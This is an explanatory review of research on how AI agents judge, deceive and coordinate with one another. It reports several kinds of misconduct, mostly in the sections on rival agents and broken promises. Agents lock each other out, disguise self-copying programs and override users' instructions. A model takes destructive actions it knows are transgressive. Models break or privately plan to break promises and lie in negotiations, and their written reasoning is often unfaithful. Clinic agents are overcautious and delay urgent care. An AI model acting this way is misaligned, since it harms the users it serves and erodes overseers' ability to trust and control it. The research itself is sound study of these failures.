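An agent explaining a partner's failure may also be biased by its own position. People tend to blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's failures on personal faults. Psychologists call this actor–observer asymmetry. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested language models for the same tendency in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*.

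The Ambiguous Failure Benchmark contains 200 accounts, written by GPT-5.1, of failures with no clear cause. Half involved a person and an agent. In the other half, one agent planned a task and another carried it out. In one kind of case, a program times out, and the cause could be a slow server or the agent that wrote the code. Each model judged every account twice, once as the agent that had failed and once as an outside reviewer. Each time it had to choose between an internal cause, such as faulty reasoning, and an external one, such as vague instructions.

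In the agent-to-agent cases, the six models blamed circumstances when they were the actor but blamed the agent when they were the reviewer in 23 to 31% of cases. They did the reverse in only 3 to 10%. If the models had merely been inconsistent, the two patterns should have been about equally common. The gap was smaller for some models, such as GPT-5, whose rates were 23% and 10%.

In cases involving a person, GPT-5.1 showed the asymmetry only 5% of the time, but it blamed the agent from both positions 94% of the time. A model that always blamed the agent would be perfectly consistent, so low asymmetry does not show that a model judges fairly.

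The models were only playing the part of the agent that had carried out the tasks. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had helped produce the results they judged. Pairs of Llama 3.3 70B agents repeatedly chose how much risk to take in search of a reward, then divided the credit or blame. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents claimed 0.031 more responsibility for successes than for failures, compared with 0.081 for people doing the same task.

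Okada and colleagues found no significant relationship between an agent's tendency to take more credit than blame and the weight it gave its partner's reward, after controlling for how far apart the partners' choices were. An agent's account of who was at fault may therefore reveal little about how it will treat its partner next, although the study tested only one model.

### Training a model to judge both roles alike

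Li and colleagues tried to reduce the asymmetry with a method called ReTAS. To train it, they needed failures with a known cause, so they used tasks in which one component finds evidence and another uses it to answer a question. They counted the cause as external to the answering agent if the necessary evidence was missing, and as internal if the evidence was sufficient but the answer was wrong.

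For each case, GPT-5.1 then wrote two examples of how to reason about it, one from a defensive actor's point of view and one from a critical reviewer's. Each example begins with the explanation that the agent's role would encourage, such as an actor blaming missing information. An argument against that explanation follows, based on the evidence, and then a conclusion, which had to be the same in both examples.

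Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to imitate these examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward the right format, the right cause and the right answer to the original question. The table compares the trained model with Qwen3-4B when it was only prompted to judge each case in both roles, with and without instructions to reason in the three steps.

| | Correct cause, financial questions | Asymmetry, financial questions | Correct cause, database questions | Asymmetry, database questions |
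|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both roles | 50.0% | 22.7% | 35.4% | 22.2% |
| Both roles, with the three steps | 57.6% | 14.1% | 45.8% | 15.6% |
| ReTAS | 71.2% | 5.4% | 61.4% | 10.2% |

Training worked better than instructions alone. Without the reward for naming the right cause, asymmetry on the financial questions rose from 5.4% to 16.8%, so learning to answer correctly was not enough. Even the fully trained model misidentified the cause in 29% of the financial cases and 39% of the database cases.

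The training also transferred to the Ambiguous Failure Benchmark. A version trained only on financial questions showed the asymmetry in 11% of agent-to-agent cases, compared with 29% for the untrained model. This means the trained model was more consistent, but we can't tell whether it was more accurate because these cases have no correct answer.

ReTAS separates an agent's faults from its circumstances, but the internal causes in these tests are mistakes, such as gaps in logic. So a model could pass every test and still be unable to tell whether a partner that had everything it needed was incompetent or unwilling.

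### Benchmarks for inferring intentions

Other benchmarks test whether models can infer what someone is trying to do. Quan and colleagues compared three kinds of agents in a word game where one player, the spy, has a different secret word from the others. Players describe their words and then vote to eliminate a suspected spy. The first kind of agent reasoned directly from the descriptions to a vote. The second guessed each player's role before working out what followed. The third also used a theorem prover, a program that checks logical arguments, to test whether the descriptions were consistent with its own word.

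The three kinds won 9.6%, 13.8% and 17.1% of their games as spies in a tournament using four models from 2024. Inferring roles before acting therefore seems to help. But a spy wins by surviving until only two players remain, which requires hiding its own role as well as inferring the others'. If every elimination were random, a spy would win a third of its games.

Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, asked about motives instead of roles. In their main scenario, a doctor discovers that a colleague is billing an insurer for services never provided. When the doctor reported the fraud, all the models tested, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, rated the doctor as less intent on harming the colleague than people did. Measurements of the internal activity of one model, Gemma 4 12B, gave no sign that it represented more malice than it reported.

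In a similar story about an insurance employee, people mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass colleagues in 8.5 to 16.3% of their explanations, while Gemma did so in at most 1%. When the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, Gemma's share rose to 55 to 93%. The true motive in these stories is unknown, so the models may be too charitable or people too suspicious. The stories also concern people, and a model might judge another AI agent differently. But the effect of the added sentence suggests that the motive a model infers can depend heavily on the background it receives.

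*Self-Driving Negotiator* (Kumar, 2026) tests whether a model can act on an intention it has inferred. The model controls a car using written descriptions of the traffic. At a junction, another driver may intend to go first or give way, and the model can infer which only from changes in that driver's speed. Always going ahead causes collisions, and always stopping leaves both cars waiting. A separate score records whether the model chose the right manoeuvre for the other driver's intention, which helps distinguish a failure to read the intention from poor control of the car.

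The best of six models succeeded in 68% of episodes, averaged over this scenario and two others. In harder versions, the other driver bluffs by braking gently as if to give way, then drives on. Kumar's scripted expert handles this by creeping forward and waiting until the other car has stopped. The bluffs misled even strong models, but random noise in the descriptions had no effect on a DeepSeek model, probably because it could average over several turns.

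The other driver in this benchmark can always carry out its intention, so the model never has to judge both intention and ability at once. A car that stops because its engine has failed would look much like one giving way, but it might still be blocking the road when it is the model's turn to move.

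## Agents that take a rival's work for sabotage

A competent agent that bears its partner no ill will can still undo everything the partner does if the two have conflicting orders. Anthropic set up such a conflict in an experiment it published in August 2026. The researchers gave three copies of the same Claude model their own virtual machines (simulated computers) and told them to rewrite the same backend, the part of an application that runs on a server. The backend was on a fourth machine. One copy was told to rewrite it in Rust, one in Go and one in TypeScript, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

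### How a false suspicion becomes true

Suppose the Rust agent finishes first and puts its version into service. The Go agent, following its own orders, replaces it with a Go version. The Rust agent restores its work and soon finds it gone again. It concludes that someone is obstructing it on purpose and shuts down the Go agent's program. Until then the Go agent had only been doing its job, but now it really is under attack. It responds in the same way, and from then on each agent is right that the other is working against it.

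All the models Anthropic tested quickly assumed that the others were getting in their way on purpose. They stopped one another's programs, disabled one another's accounts and deployed increasingly aggressive software that could copy itself. Some disguised their programs as harmless system tools or as another agent's work.

The Rust agent could have learned more from what replaced its backend than from how often it was replaced. A saboteur only has to break the backend, whereas an agent with a conflicting assignment installs a working version in another language. Both would remove the Rust version about equally often, so seeing it happen repeatedly could not have corrected the mistake. Whether the replacement works stops being a useful clue once the fighting starts, because an agent defending its assignment then breaks things too.

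Forgiveness can end a feud between two tit-for-tat players, but it would not have been enough here. The agents' orders would still have conflicted, so the next replacement would soon have followed.

Agents can look hostile even when their orders don't conflict. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. An agent whose jobs never got through could easily have mistaken all these requests for an attack, even though it was sending some of them itself.

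Anthropic infers the agents' motives from what they wrote and did, and not every note suggests that an agent mistook the others for saboteurs. In one, the model Mythos Preview considered revoking the other agents' access, which it called "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed that harm against an endless fight that would make the server unusable. An agent may therefore lock out others it regards as colleagues to stop the damage, without believing that they meant any harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Mythos 5, reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Measurements of its internal activity indicate that it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive, so an agent may know it is doing wrong and still only be trying to finish its assignment.

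The causal test proposed by Ward and colleagues could distinguish an agent that fights to keep its version in service from one that wants to punish the others. If the researchers guaranteed that the agent's version would stay in service, only the first kind would lose its reason to fight.

### How the episodes ended

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four groups by outcome. An episode ended by force if one agent settled it by locking the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all the agents agreed on a resolution. The remaining episodes never settled.

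Most episodes with the two earliest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or did not settle, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Most episodes with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled within two hours. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes.

That figure reflects only how each episode ended. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out before restoring their access and agreeing to a truce. An agent that has just been locked out cannot know whether its partner will restore its access. Anthropic observes that models that are better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and can resort to force more quickly.

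In the successful episodes, agents recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They said so in text files or in notes attached to code changes. Many apologised, removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had behaved badly itself. The explanations were probably more useful than the apologies because the other agents could check them. For example, if an agent says it was told to use Go, the versions it kept installing should all be in Go.

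Anthropic suspects that agents need two things to settle such conflicts by themselves. They need the habit of considering what others are trying to do and how they will react. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do this, kept escalating and behaved worst of all the models. Agents also need the judgment to stop and defer to a human when instructions are ambiguous, which is hard to combine with training them to overcome obstacles unsupervised. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) that more aggressive training may make agents overeager. Increasingly subtle mistakes could then start conflicts, even between agents that are supposed to be cooperating.

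Because all three agents in an episode were copies of one model, the results may not carry over to mixed groups. Copies tend to make the same choices. When 30 agents in another experiment started work at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. Three copies are likely to become suspicious of one another at about the same time, but they may also find the same compromise acceptable. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude models. It is unclear how often Mythos 5 would reach a truce with another company's agent.

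### Truces that the users did not choose

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled the conflict with a bake-off, a contest to see which language performed best. In one case, the Rust agent expected Rust to win and judged the proposal self-serving but principled. It looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others, and reminded itself in its reasoning to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

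*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) argues that the truce succeeded but the delegation failed, because two of the three users did not get what they had asked for. If the backend can run in only one language, any settlement would have disappointed at least two users. The more serious problem is that the agents chose the winner themselves, using a test that one of them had designed to suit its own side. A user might have wanted Go for a reason unrelated to performance.

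The same commentary recommends limiting agents' permissions and setting rules they cannot negotiate away, including conditions under which they must stop and return the decision to a human. The researchers had given every agent full administrator rights, which made the lockouts possible. Tighter permissions would limit the damage from a misreading, but an agent could still misread its partner. The researchers created the conflict themselves, although the design was inspired by behaviour Anthropic had seen in real use. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how such conflicts develop and end, but it cannot show how common they are.

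An agent can also yield to other agents too easily. Anderson thinks it is important to ask how readily agents will abandon their own task for one a group assigns. When a group of OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face, at least one reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing so.

### A separate agent for each user

Most conflicts between users are less absolute than an order to use three languages for one backend. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied requests that compete for a limited resource but leave room for compromise. They compared a single agent serving all the users with a team in which each user had a separate agent. They tested up to five models in 77 scenarios, divided among four environments:

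- **Token budget:** Agents for 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight budget for running AI models, which is too small for all their jobs.
- **Merge queue:** Four agents each try to get a fix into a shared codebase before a release deadline, but there is not enough testing capacity for all four fixes.
- **Clinic:** Agents book urgent patients into a full calendar, which requires moving someone else's routine appointment.
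- **Personal assistant:** Agents for 4, 8 or 16 people arrange a shared food order, restaurant reservation or trip. One person makes a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish.

The researchers plan to release every environment except the merge queue as a benchmark called MAMUBench. The table shows how two models did in the first three environments when the separate agents could message one another. The clinic figures are the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing theirs. The other figures are percentages of the best achievable result.

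| | Opus 5, single agent | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, single agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Merge queue | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In the personal assistant environment, the single agent honoured the specific request about twice as often as the team. Messages helped greatly with the token budget, where teams that could not communicate scored only 7% and 2%. They did not always help in the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes. Opus 5 teams scored 81.0% there without messages and 69.5% with them.

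### Harm without hostility

One of the budget scenarios shows why agents sometimes have to interfere with one another's work. Four users have jobs that need 288 million tokens in total, but the budget is 100 million. All the jobs start automatically and take about 15 hours. If no agent cancels anything, the jobs will use up the budget in a little over five hours and none will finish. The budget could instead cover all 40 of one user's product launch tests and five of another user's ten research runs.

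In Paliskara and colleagues' study, any agent could cancel any job. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other agents' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, while Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 agents never did. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher than episodes of the same scenario without it. An agent that loses a job could easily suspect sabotage, even though the other agent may only be trying to make the best use of the budget. The researchers used Sonnet 5 to judge whether the agents had consented, and they did not check its judgments against human judgments.

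In the clinic, agents were often too reluctant to disturb anyone. When Opus 5 agents failed to book an urgent patient in time, they had usually chosen a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment. Lack of information was not the main reason, because even when the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, the agent had all of them in 57% of the cases where it failed to book in time.

The group orders and bookings most closely resemble the problem of the missing file. In 94 to 99% of completed team episodes, the request went to the agent that placed the order. But it was in the text that agent was working from in only 47 to 67% of episodes, because the agent could place the order before the message reached it. Teams honoured the request 56 to 68% of the time when the ordering agent could see it, and 19 to 36% of the time when it could not. An agent that had sent the request and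 then saw the wrong order might reasonably conclude that its partner had ignored it, although in many cases the partner had not yet seen the request.

In 65 to 77% of team episodes, depending on the model, at least one agent made a change that went against the request, such as removing an item the person wanted. The study counts such a change as an override even if the agent did not know about the request, so an override is not evidence of bad intentions.

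Agents also made claims about people that their information did not support. Opus 5, as the judge, found such claims in 58% of Opus 5 episodes and 53% of Sonnet 5 episodes. For example, an agent might write that another user had agreed to pay more when nobody had asked her. Her own agent could then appear to break an agreement she never made. Paliskara and colleagues do not show that either the overrides or the unsupported claims caused the teams' worse results. They also did not check the judge's findings against human judgments.

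### Fixes that depend on the cause

With the token budget, adding an agent to lead the team raised the team's score at every team size, by between 13 and 57 percentage points. In groups of four and eight users, leads told to rank jobs strictly by value even outperformed the single agent. The comparison is not entirely fair, because every lead was also told to spend the budget where it would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the single agent was told only to do its best for everyone.

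The users in these scenarios were also simulated, and some were unusually candid. One told her agent that her job could wait until Friday. Real users competing for a budget might exaggerate how urgent their work is, which would make it harder for a lead to rank the jobs.

In the merge queue, agents mainly needed to know which fixes mattered most. Teams reached 97% of the best result when every agent knew the release manager's priority order and a lead announced which fix to drop. Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead once they knew the order.

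The clinic agents needed clearer permission to act. The most effective instructions told them to insist on a same-day appointment for urgent patients, to use information from other callers, and to make the booking before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5, well above the single agent's results in the table.

The researchers reran failed team episodes involving group orders and bookings. Without any changes, Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 45.5% of reruns and Sonnet 5 teams in 30.3%. When the system blocked an agent from placing the order until it had read all its messages, these figures rose to 73.1% and 62.3%. Allowing only a lead to place the order made almost no difference (47.4% and 29.4%), probably because the lead could still place it before reading its messages.

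## What an agent's messages and written reasoning reveal

Making an agent read its messages before it acts helps only if the messages are credible. An agent waiting for a file can ask whether its partner is willing to send it, but the partner can answer yes even if it is unwilling. Economists call such statements cheap talk because the speaker loses nothing by making them and is not bound by them, and the listener cannot check them.

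### When a costless statement carries information

In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modeled how much cheap talk can convey when the speaker and listener want slightly different things. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) turns that model into a test for language models.

Suppose an agent must decide what share of a computing budget to give a partner's job. Only the partner knows what share the job needs, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The agent wants to give exactly what the job needs, but the partner wants 0.12 more. If the agent believed any number it received, the partner would report 0.12 more than the job needs, so the agent cannot trust exact numbers.

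The agent can, however, believe a partner that chooses between only two messages, "less than 0.26" and "more than 0.26". It responds with the midpoint of the stated range, 0.13 for the lower and 0.63 for the higher. A partner whose job needs 0.20 would like to get 0.32, which is closer to 0.13 than to 0.63, so it does best by telling the truth. The dividing line is at 0.26 because a partner that needs exactly 0.26 would like 0.38, which is equally far from both responses.

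As interests diverge, the partner can credibly make fewer distinctions. If b is the extra share it wants, it can use N different messages honestly only if

2bN(N − 1) < 1

With b = 0.01, this allows seven messages, each for a different range. With b = 0.12 it allows two. With b = 0.25 or more it allows only one, so the agent learns nothing from it. If b is zero, the partner can state the exact number and the agent can believe it.

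Announcements about a player's next move follow the same logic. When two players only need to choose the same side, "I'll go left" is believable because the speaker gains nothing by misleading its partner. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player benefits from its partner's cooperation whatever it plans to do, so a player that plans to defect has as much reason to promise cooperation as one that plans to cooperate. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves that cheap talk, meaning messages that don't directly affect the sender's payoff, conveys nothing in a similar game where some senders always choose conflict but every sender wants the receiver to cooperate. Messages become partly informative if sending them reduces the sender's payoff even slightly, by an amount that differs in the right way between the types of sender. According to *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*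 (2026), a reliable record or repeated dealings can also make cheap talk credible.

The eight language models in Hasani Balyani and colleagues' test revealed far more than the theory predicts. They usually reported the true value plus b. With b = 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. With b = 0.12, the messages averaged 0.82 on a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (full information), excluding one model that often broke the required format. The most informative honest strategy in Crawford and Sobel's model scores 0.18. A listener that knows b can subtract it to recover the true value, but one that thinks the speaker is neutral will be misled.

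This openness does not show that the models would be honest if vagueness benefited them. The simulated listener had learned to interpret each model's messages, so a vague model would have scored lower than an open one. Some of the models could also be vague in the way the theory describes. When told how many ranges to use, the four reasoning models stated a correct range in 20 to 99% of their messages.

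### Whether language models do what they announce

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, assigned public promises to nine models in six games, then let the models choose their actions in private. The models broke 56.6% of the promises on average, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. However, the models had not chosen the promises themselves, and the instructions told each model to maximise its own outcome.

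Many of the broken promises did no harm to the group. Models broke their promises 72.9% of the time when doing so would raise their own payoff without hurting the others, compared with 38.4% when the gain came at the group's expense. In a fishing game, models often caught fewer fish than they had promised when this kept the lake's fish stock from collapsing.

In a later experiment, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the models made their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds, and each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose an action. How often a model followed its announcements depended heavily on the game. In the Diner's Dilemma, where five diners split the bill and each gains by ordering an expensive dish, GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements. It broke only 15.3% in Weakest Link, where everyone's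 reward depends on the lowest effort in the group and nobody gains by working harder or less hard than the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke an announcement in Weakest Link, but did so 61.9% of the time in a game where someone must volunteer to bear a cost for the others. These differences broadly fit the theory of cheap talk, since interests are most closely aligned in Weakest Link.

A broken announcement can also turn out better than a kept one. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.2 broke their word about equally often. The Llama agents announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, and earned 2.99 points each per round, almost the 3 points they would get if everyone always ordered the cheap dish. The GPT-5.2 agents did the reverse and earned 2.00. A partner that only counted broken promises would judge the two models equally untrustworthy.

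The models also differed in how they treated other agents' announcements. The table shows the average points per round in the Diner's Dilemma when one agent joined four copies of another model and announced first.

| Group | Lone agent | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick among GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Llama 4 Maverick among Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 among GPT-5.2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

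Llama acted as if announcements were commitments. When the others announced the cheap dish but ordered expensive ones, Llama ordered the cheap dish and paid part of the cost of theirs. Its score fell further when it announced last, after everyone else. It did not learn to discount the announcements over the ten rounds.

At first, Claude and GPT-5.2 announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one about 90% of the time. Within a few rounds they were truthfully announcing the expensive dish, and their average trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 on a five-point scale. Their payoffs stayed the same because they had ordered the expensive dish all along. So an agent can become honest about its intentions without becoming more cooperative.

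A mismatch between words and actions can also come from confusion. Ufeoshi and colleagues describe a case in which Claude called both players choosing Option A cooperation, although Option A was defection. If an agent with this misunderstanding proposed cooperating and then defected, its partner would probably conclude that it had lied.

Broken promises are even harder to separate from inability in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and then move at the same time. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) used language models to identify promises in the negotiations and check them against the next moves. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51.2%, with two other models in between. The four models broke 66 to 76% of their promises to support another player's units, but only 10 to 30% of their promises to stay neutral.

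Duffy and colleagues suggest that models keep the promises that restrict them least, but some of the apparent betrayals in their study may have been failed attempts to help. The study counted a failure to act as a broken promise. Keeping a promise of neutrality often requires a player to do nothing, while keeping a promise of support requires a correctly written order, and the models' support orders were frequently invalid.

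### Bargaining and dealing with strangers

Negotiators have more opportunities to mislead because they can make claims about their costs, deadlines and other offers. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), 13 models negotiated in scenarios adapted from business-school courses, and language-model judges looked for lies. The lie rate was about 11% for Grok 4, 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 40% for Gemini 3 Pro.

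Models often lied more when they were negotiating only over price, where one side's gain was the other's loss. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate was 50.4% in these negotiations and 23.3% in those with several issues, where both sides could gain by trading concessions. Cheap-talk theory would predict this difference, although Zhu and colleagues also point out that claims in price bargaining are harder to check. Agents that lied more than the other side tended to get a slightly larger share of the gains.

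*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) reports a simpler test in which lying did not lead to better deals. Buyers and sellers bargained over groceries, and in some conditions one side knew both sides' price limits while the other knew only its own. The informed sides averaged between 1.01 and 1.26 for honesty on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means "misleading but technically true". The uninformed sides were slightly too trusting, yet they got 58 to 70% of the gains from trade because they made ambitious opening offers and the informed sides gave way.

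Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to make larger profits. They did not reward deception, but honesty fell by as much as 0.72 points in the trained sellers and 0.35 in the trained buyers. In one version, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so buyers lost money by agreeing to it. If an agent knows that a developer trained its partner for profit, it has a reason to discount what the partner says about prices from the start.

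The 2024 Concordia contest tested whether language-model agents could find opportunities for mutual gain with unfamiliar partners, which takes more than judging whether a partner is truthful. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Twenty-five teams submitted agents for five kinds of situation, such as haggling over fruit, organising a strike and negotiating an alliance between two villages. The final tests changed the time, the place and the other players, so the teams could not prepare for particular partners. Most of the group used the submitted agent's strategy in some tests, while in others the agent joined a group of players who behaved differently.

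The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from the worst possible score (0) to the best (1), and only five did significantly better than a simple baseline agent. When a situation called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour, each of these requirements reduced the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

Smith and colleagues also used a language model to compare the strategy in each agent's code with the agent's behavior. Some agents failed to carry out their designers' plans because they got distracted, lost track of their goals or made selfish choices. Smith and colleagues often attribute these failures to the weakness of the underlying model. Every team had to use Gemma 2 9B, a small model from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. A partner could easily have mistaken an agent that had lost track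 of its goals for a selfish one.

### Written reasoning as evidence of intention

A chain of thought is the text a language model writes before it answers or acts. Although the model does not address this text to its partner, as it does a message, the text is useful evidence of intention only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model actually reached its decision. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets two conditions for this. The reasoning must contain enough information to determine the answer, and the model must use the reasoning to produce it. A text can meet only the first condition if the model takes its answer straight from the prompt and writes a convincing justification alongside it.

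Researchers often test faithfulness by inserting a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical version:

1. The researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again, but add that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is one of the other options, chosen at random.
3. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the professor's answer, since the hint probably caused the change.
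4. Another language model checks whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

If the answer changes but the reasoning never mentions the professor, the reasoning has left out something that affected the decision. The method resembles Ward and colleagues' causal test of intention, because both involve changing one thing and checking whether the behaviour changes.

The same paper argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Any written explanation leaves things out, and an incomplete one may still give some of the real reasons. To test faithfulness without relying on what the text mentions, researchers can make the model unlearn a step of its reasoning and check whether its answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026), which includes this method in its review of the research, also notes that reasoning is frequently unfaithful in ordinary use, without planted hints, and that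 faithfulness depends on the task as well as the model. So a model may faithfully explain its answers to science questions but not its bargaining.

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, a language-model judge rated the written reasoning in 20,428 cases where a model had broken a promise. For most models, the reasoning usually showed little or no awareness of the break. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly pursuing higher payoffs without reflecting on their promises. That is plausible, but hint tests show that a factor can influence a model's decision without appearing in its written reasoning, and these models were asked for only a brief explanation.

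The private plans in *When Agents Lie* suggest more deliberate deception. In the games where GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick broke their word most often, they had already described the break in their plans more than 90% of the time. For example, an agent might plan to announce the cheap dish and order the expensive one. These plans are stronger evidence than the notes in the free-sharing study by Yadav and colleagues, where the notes came after the actions in each reply. In *When Agents Lie*, each agent saw its own plan again just before it acted, so the plan could influence its choice.

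But the instructions may have encouraged such plans, because they asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say. The plans were much less revealing in one game. When GPT-5.2 broke its word about volunteering, its plan had described the break only 4.5% of the time. It may have changed its plan after seeing the other announcements. Shi and colleagues caution that even a plan that matches the agent's action may not reflect the process that produced the action.

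An agent usually cannot read its partner's reasoning. The A2A protocol keeps it hidden, and in the bargaining and promise experiments the players saw only one another's messages and moves. A developer could share its agent's reasoning, but the other agent would have to trust that it was complete and unedited. Reasoning written for another agent to read would also be another form of cheap talk.

### Deciding which partner to believe

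An agent that cannot check a partner's reasoning can still compare what the partner says with what others say. Anthropic tested this in two experiments published in August 2026. In one, an agent relied on four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, and nobody warned it that a scout might be unreliable.

Anthropic compared the models with two simple policies, one that trusted every report and one that permanently ignored a scout once two others had contradicted it. Newer models generally came closer to the best possible results. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 continued to choose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

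The other experiment tested whether agents would listen to a colleague who was right. Groups of four discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted for one. The facts that everyone knew favoured the worse option, but individual members knew other facts that should have changed the decision. Mythos 5 groups chose the better option in about 85% of episodes. Groups of the other models did so in only 17 to 36%, well below the 50% expected from random choice.

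A single agent that had all the facts chose correctly almost every time, so the difficulty of the decision does not explain the groups' failures. Either the members with the decisive facts did not mention or stress them, or the other members gave those facts too little weight. The voting results alone cannot show which happened.

Making agents more suspicious in general would not solve both problems. Suppose three agents recommend a supplier and a fourth reports that the supplier is about to go bankrupt. The others should ignore the fourth agent if it is the lying scout, but ignoring it could be disastrous if it is the only one that has read the supplier's accounts. An agent that gives less weight to every lone objection will believe fewer false warnings but dismiss more true ones, and making it more trusting will have the opposite effect.

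An agent should judge the lone report by how it conflicts with the others. In the scout experiment, the liar contradicted other scouts about the same fact, such as the speed of a particular route. In the group experiment, the decisive facts contradicted the others' conclusion but none of the facts they had reported. An agent should therefore be more suspicious when two partners disagree about something both could observe, and more open when one partner adds something the others had no chance to see. A lone partner could still invent such a fact, so the agent should also ask for evidence it can check, such as the supplier's accounts.

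Mythos 5's results in both experiments suggest that a model can be wary of a liar and still listen to a lone colleague. Anthropic found that all the models understood in the abstract that sources have their own incentives and that a consensus can be wrong, but they didn't habitually act on this without a prompt.

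## Commitments that make an agent's intentions matter less

An agent that cannot tell whether its partner's promise is sincere may still be able to rely on it if the partner would lose more than it gained by breaking it. A commitment device is anything that binds an agent to a future action or makes the agent lose something by departing from it. If the device is strong enough, the agent relying on the promise needs to know only that its partner understands the terms, can carry them out and cares about what it would lose by breaking them, not why it cooperates.

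Suppose two players of the prisoner's dilemma sign a binding agreement that anyone who defects must pay the other t points. If both defect, the payments cancel. Against a partner that cooperates, a player gets 3 points by cooperating and 5 − t by defecting, so cooperation is better if t is more than 2. Against a partner that defects, it gets t by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperation is better if t is more than 1. Any payment above 2 therefore makes cooperation the better choice whatever the partner does. With a payment of 2.5, the payoffs are:

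| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| **Defect** | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

Two self-interested players get 1 point each without the agreement and 3 each with it, so both have a reason to sign. The information-sharing bonus that nearly tripled o3's output also changed the incentives, but it rewarded helping instead of penalizing refusal.

A payment of 2.5 would not deter every partner. A partner that wanted to lower the other player's score as much as it wanted to raise its own would be indifferent between cooperating and defecting, since defecting lowers both scores by half a point. If the payment is at least 3, a player that cooperates gets at least 3 points even when its partner defects, so the partner's motives don't matter to it as long as the partner pays.

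### Contracts between learning agents

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, gave learning agents contracts of this kind. One agent proposes a rule that transfers reward between agents depending on what happens in the game. If any agent rejects the rule, the agents play the original game. If all accept it, they can still choose any action, but the rule changes the reward for each action. The simulation makes the transfers automatically, so no agent can withhold them.

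Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if the agents can observe everything in the game and have a rich enough set of contracts to choose from, every stable outcome gives the highest possible total reward. An outcome is stable if no agent could gain by changing its policy at any point in the game. The contract doesn't depend on the agents' reasons, but it has to identify who departed from the agreed behaviour, which generally means observing every agent's actions. Observing only the results is enough if each agent's departure would affect the results differently.

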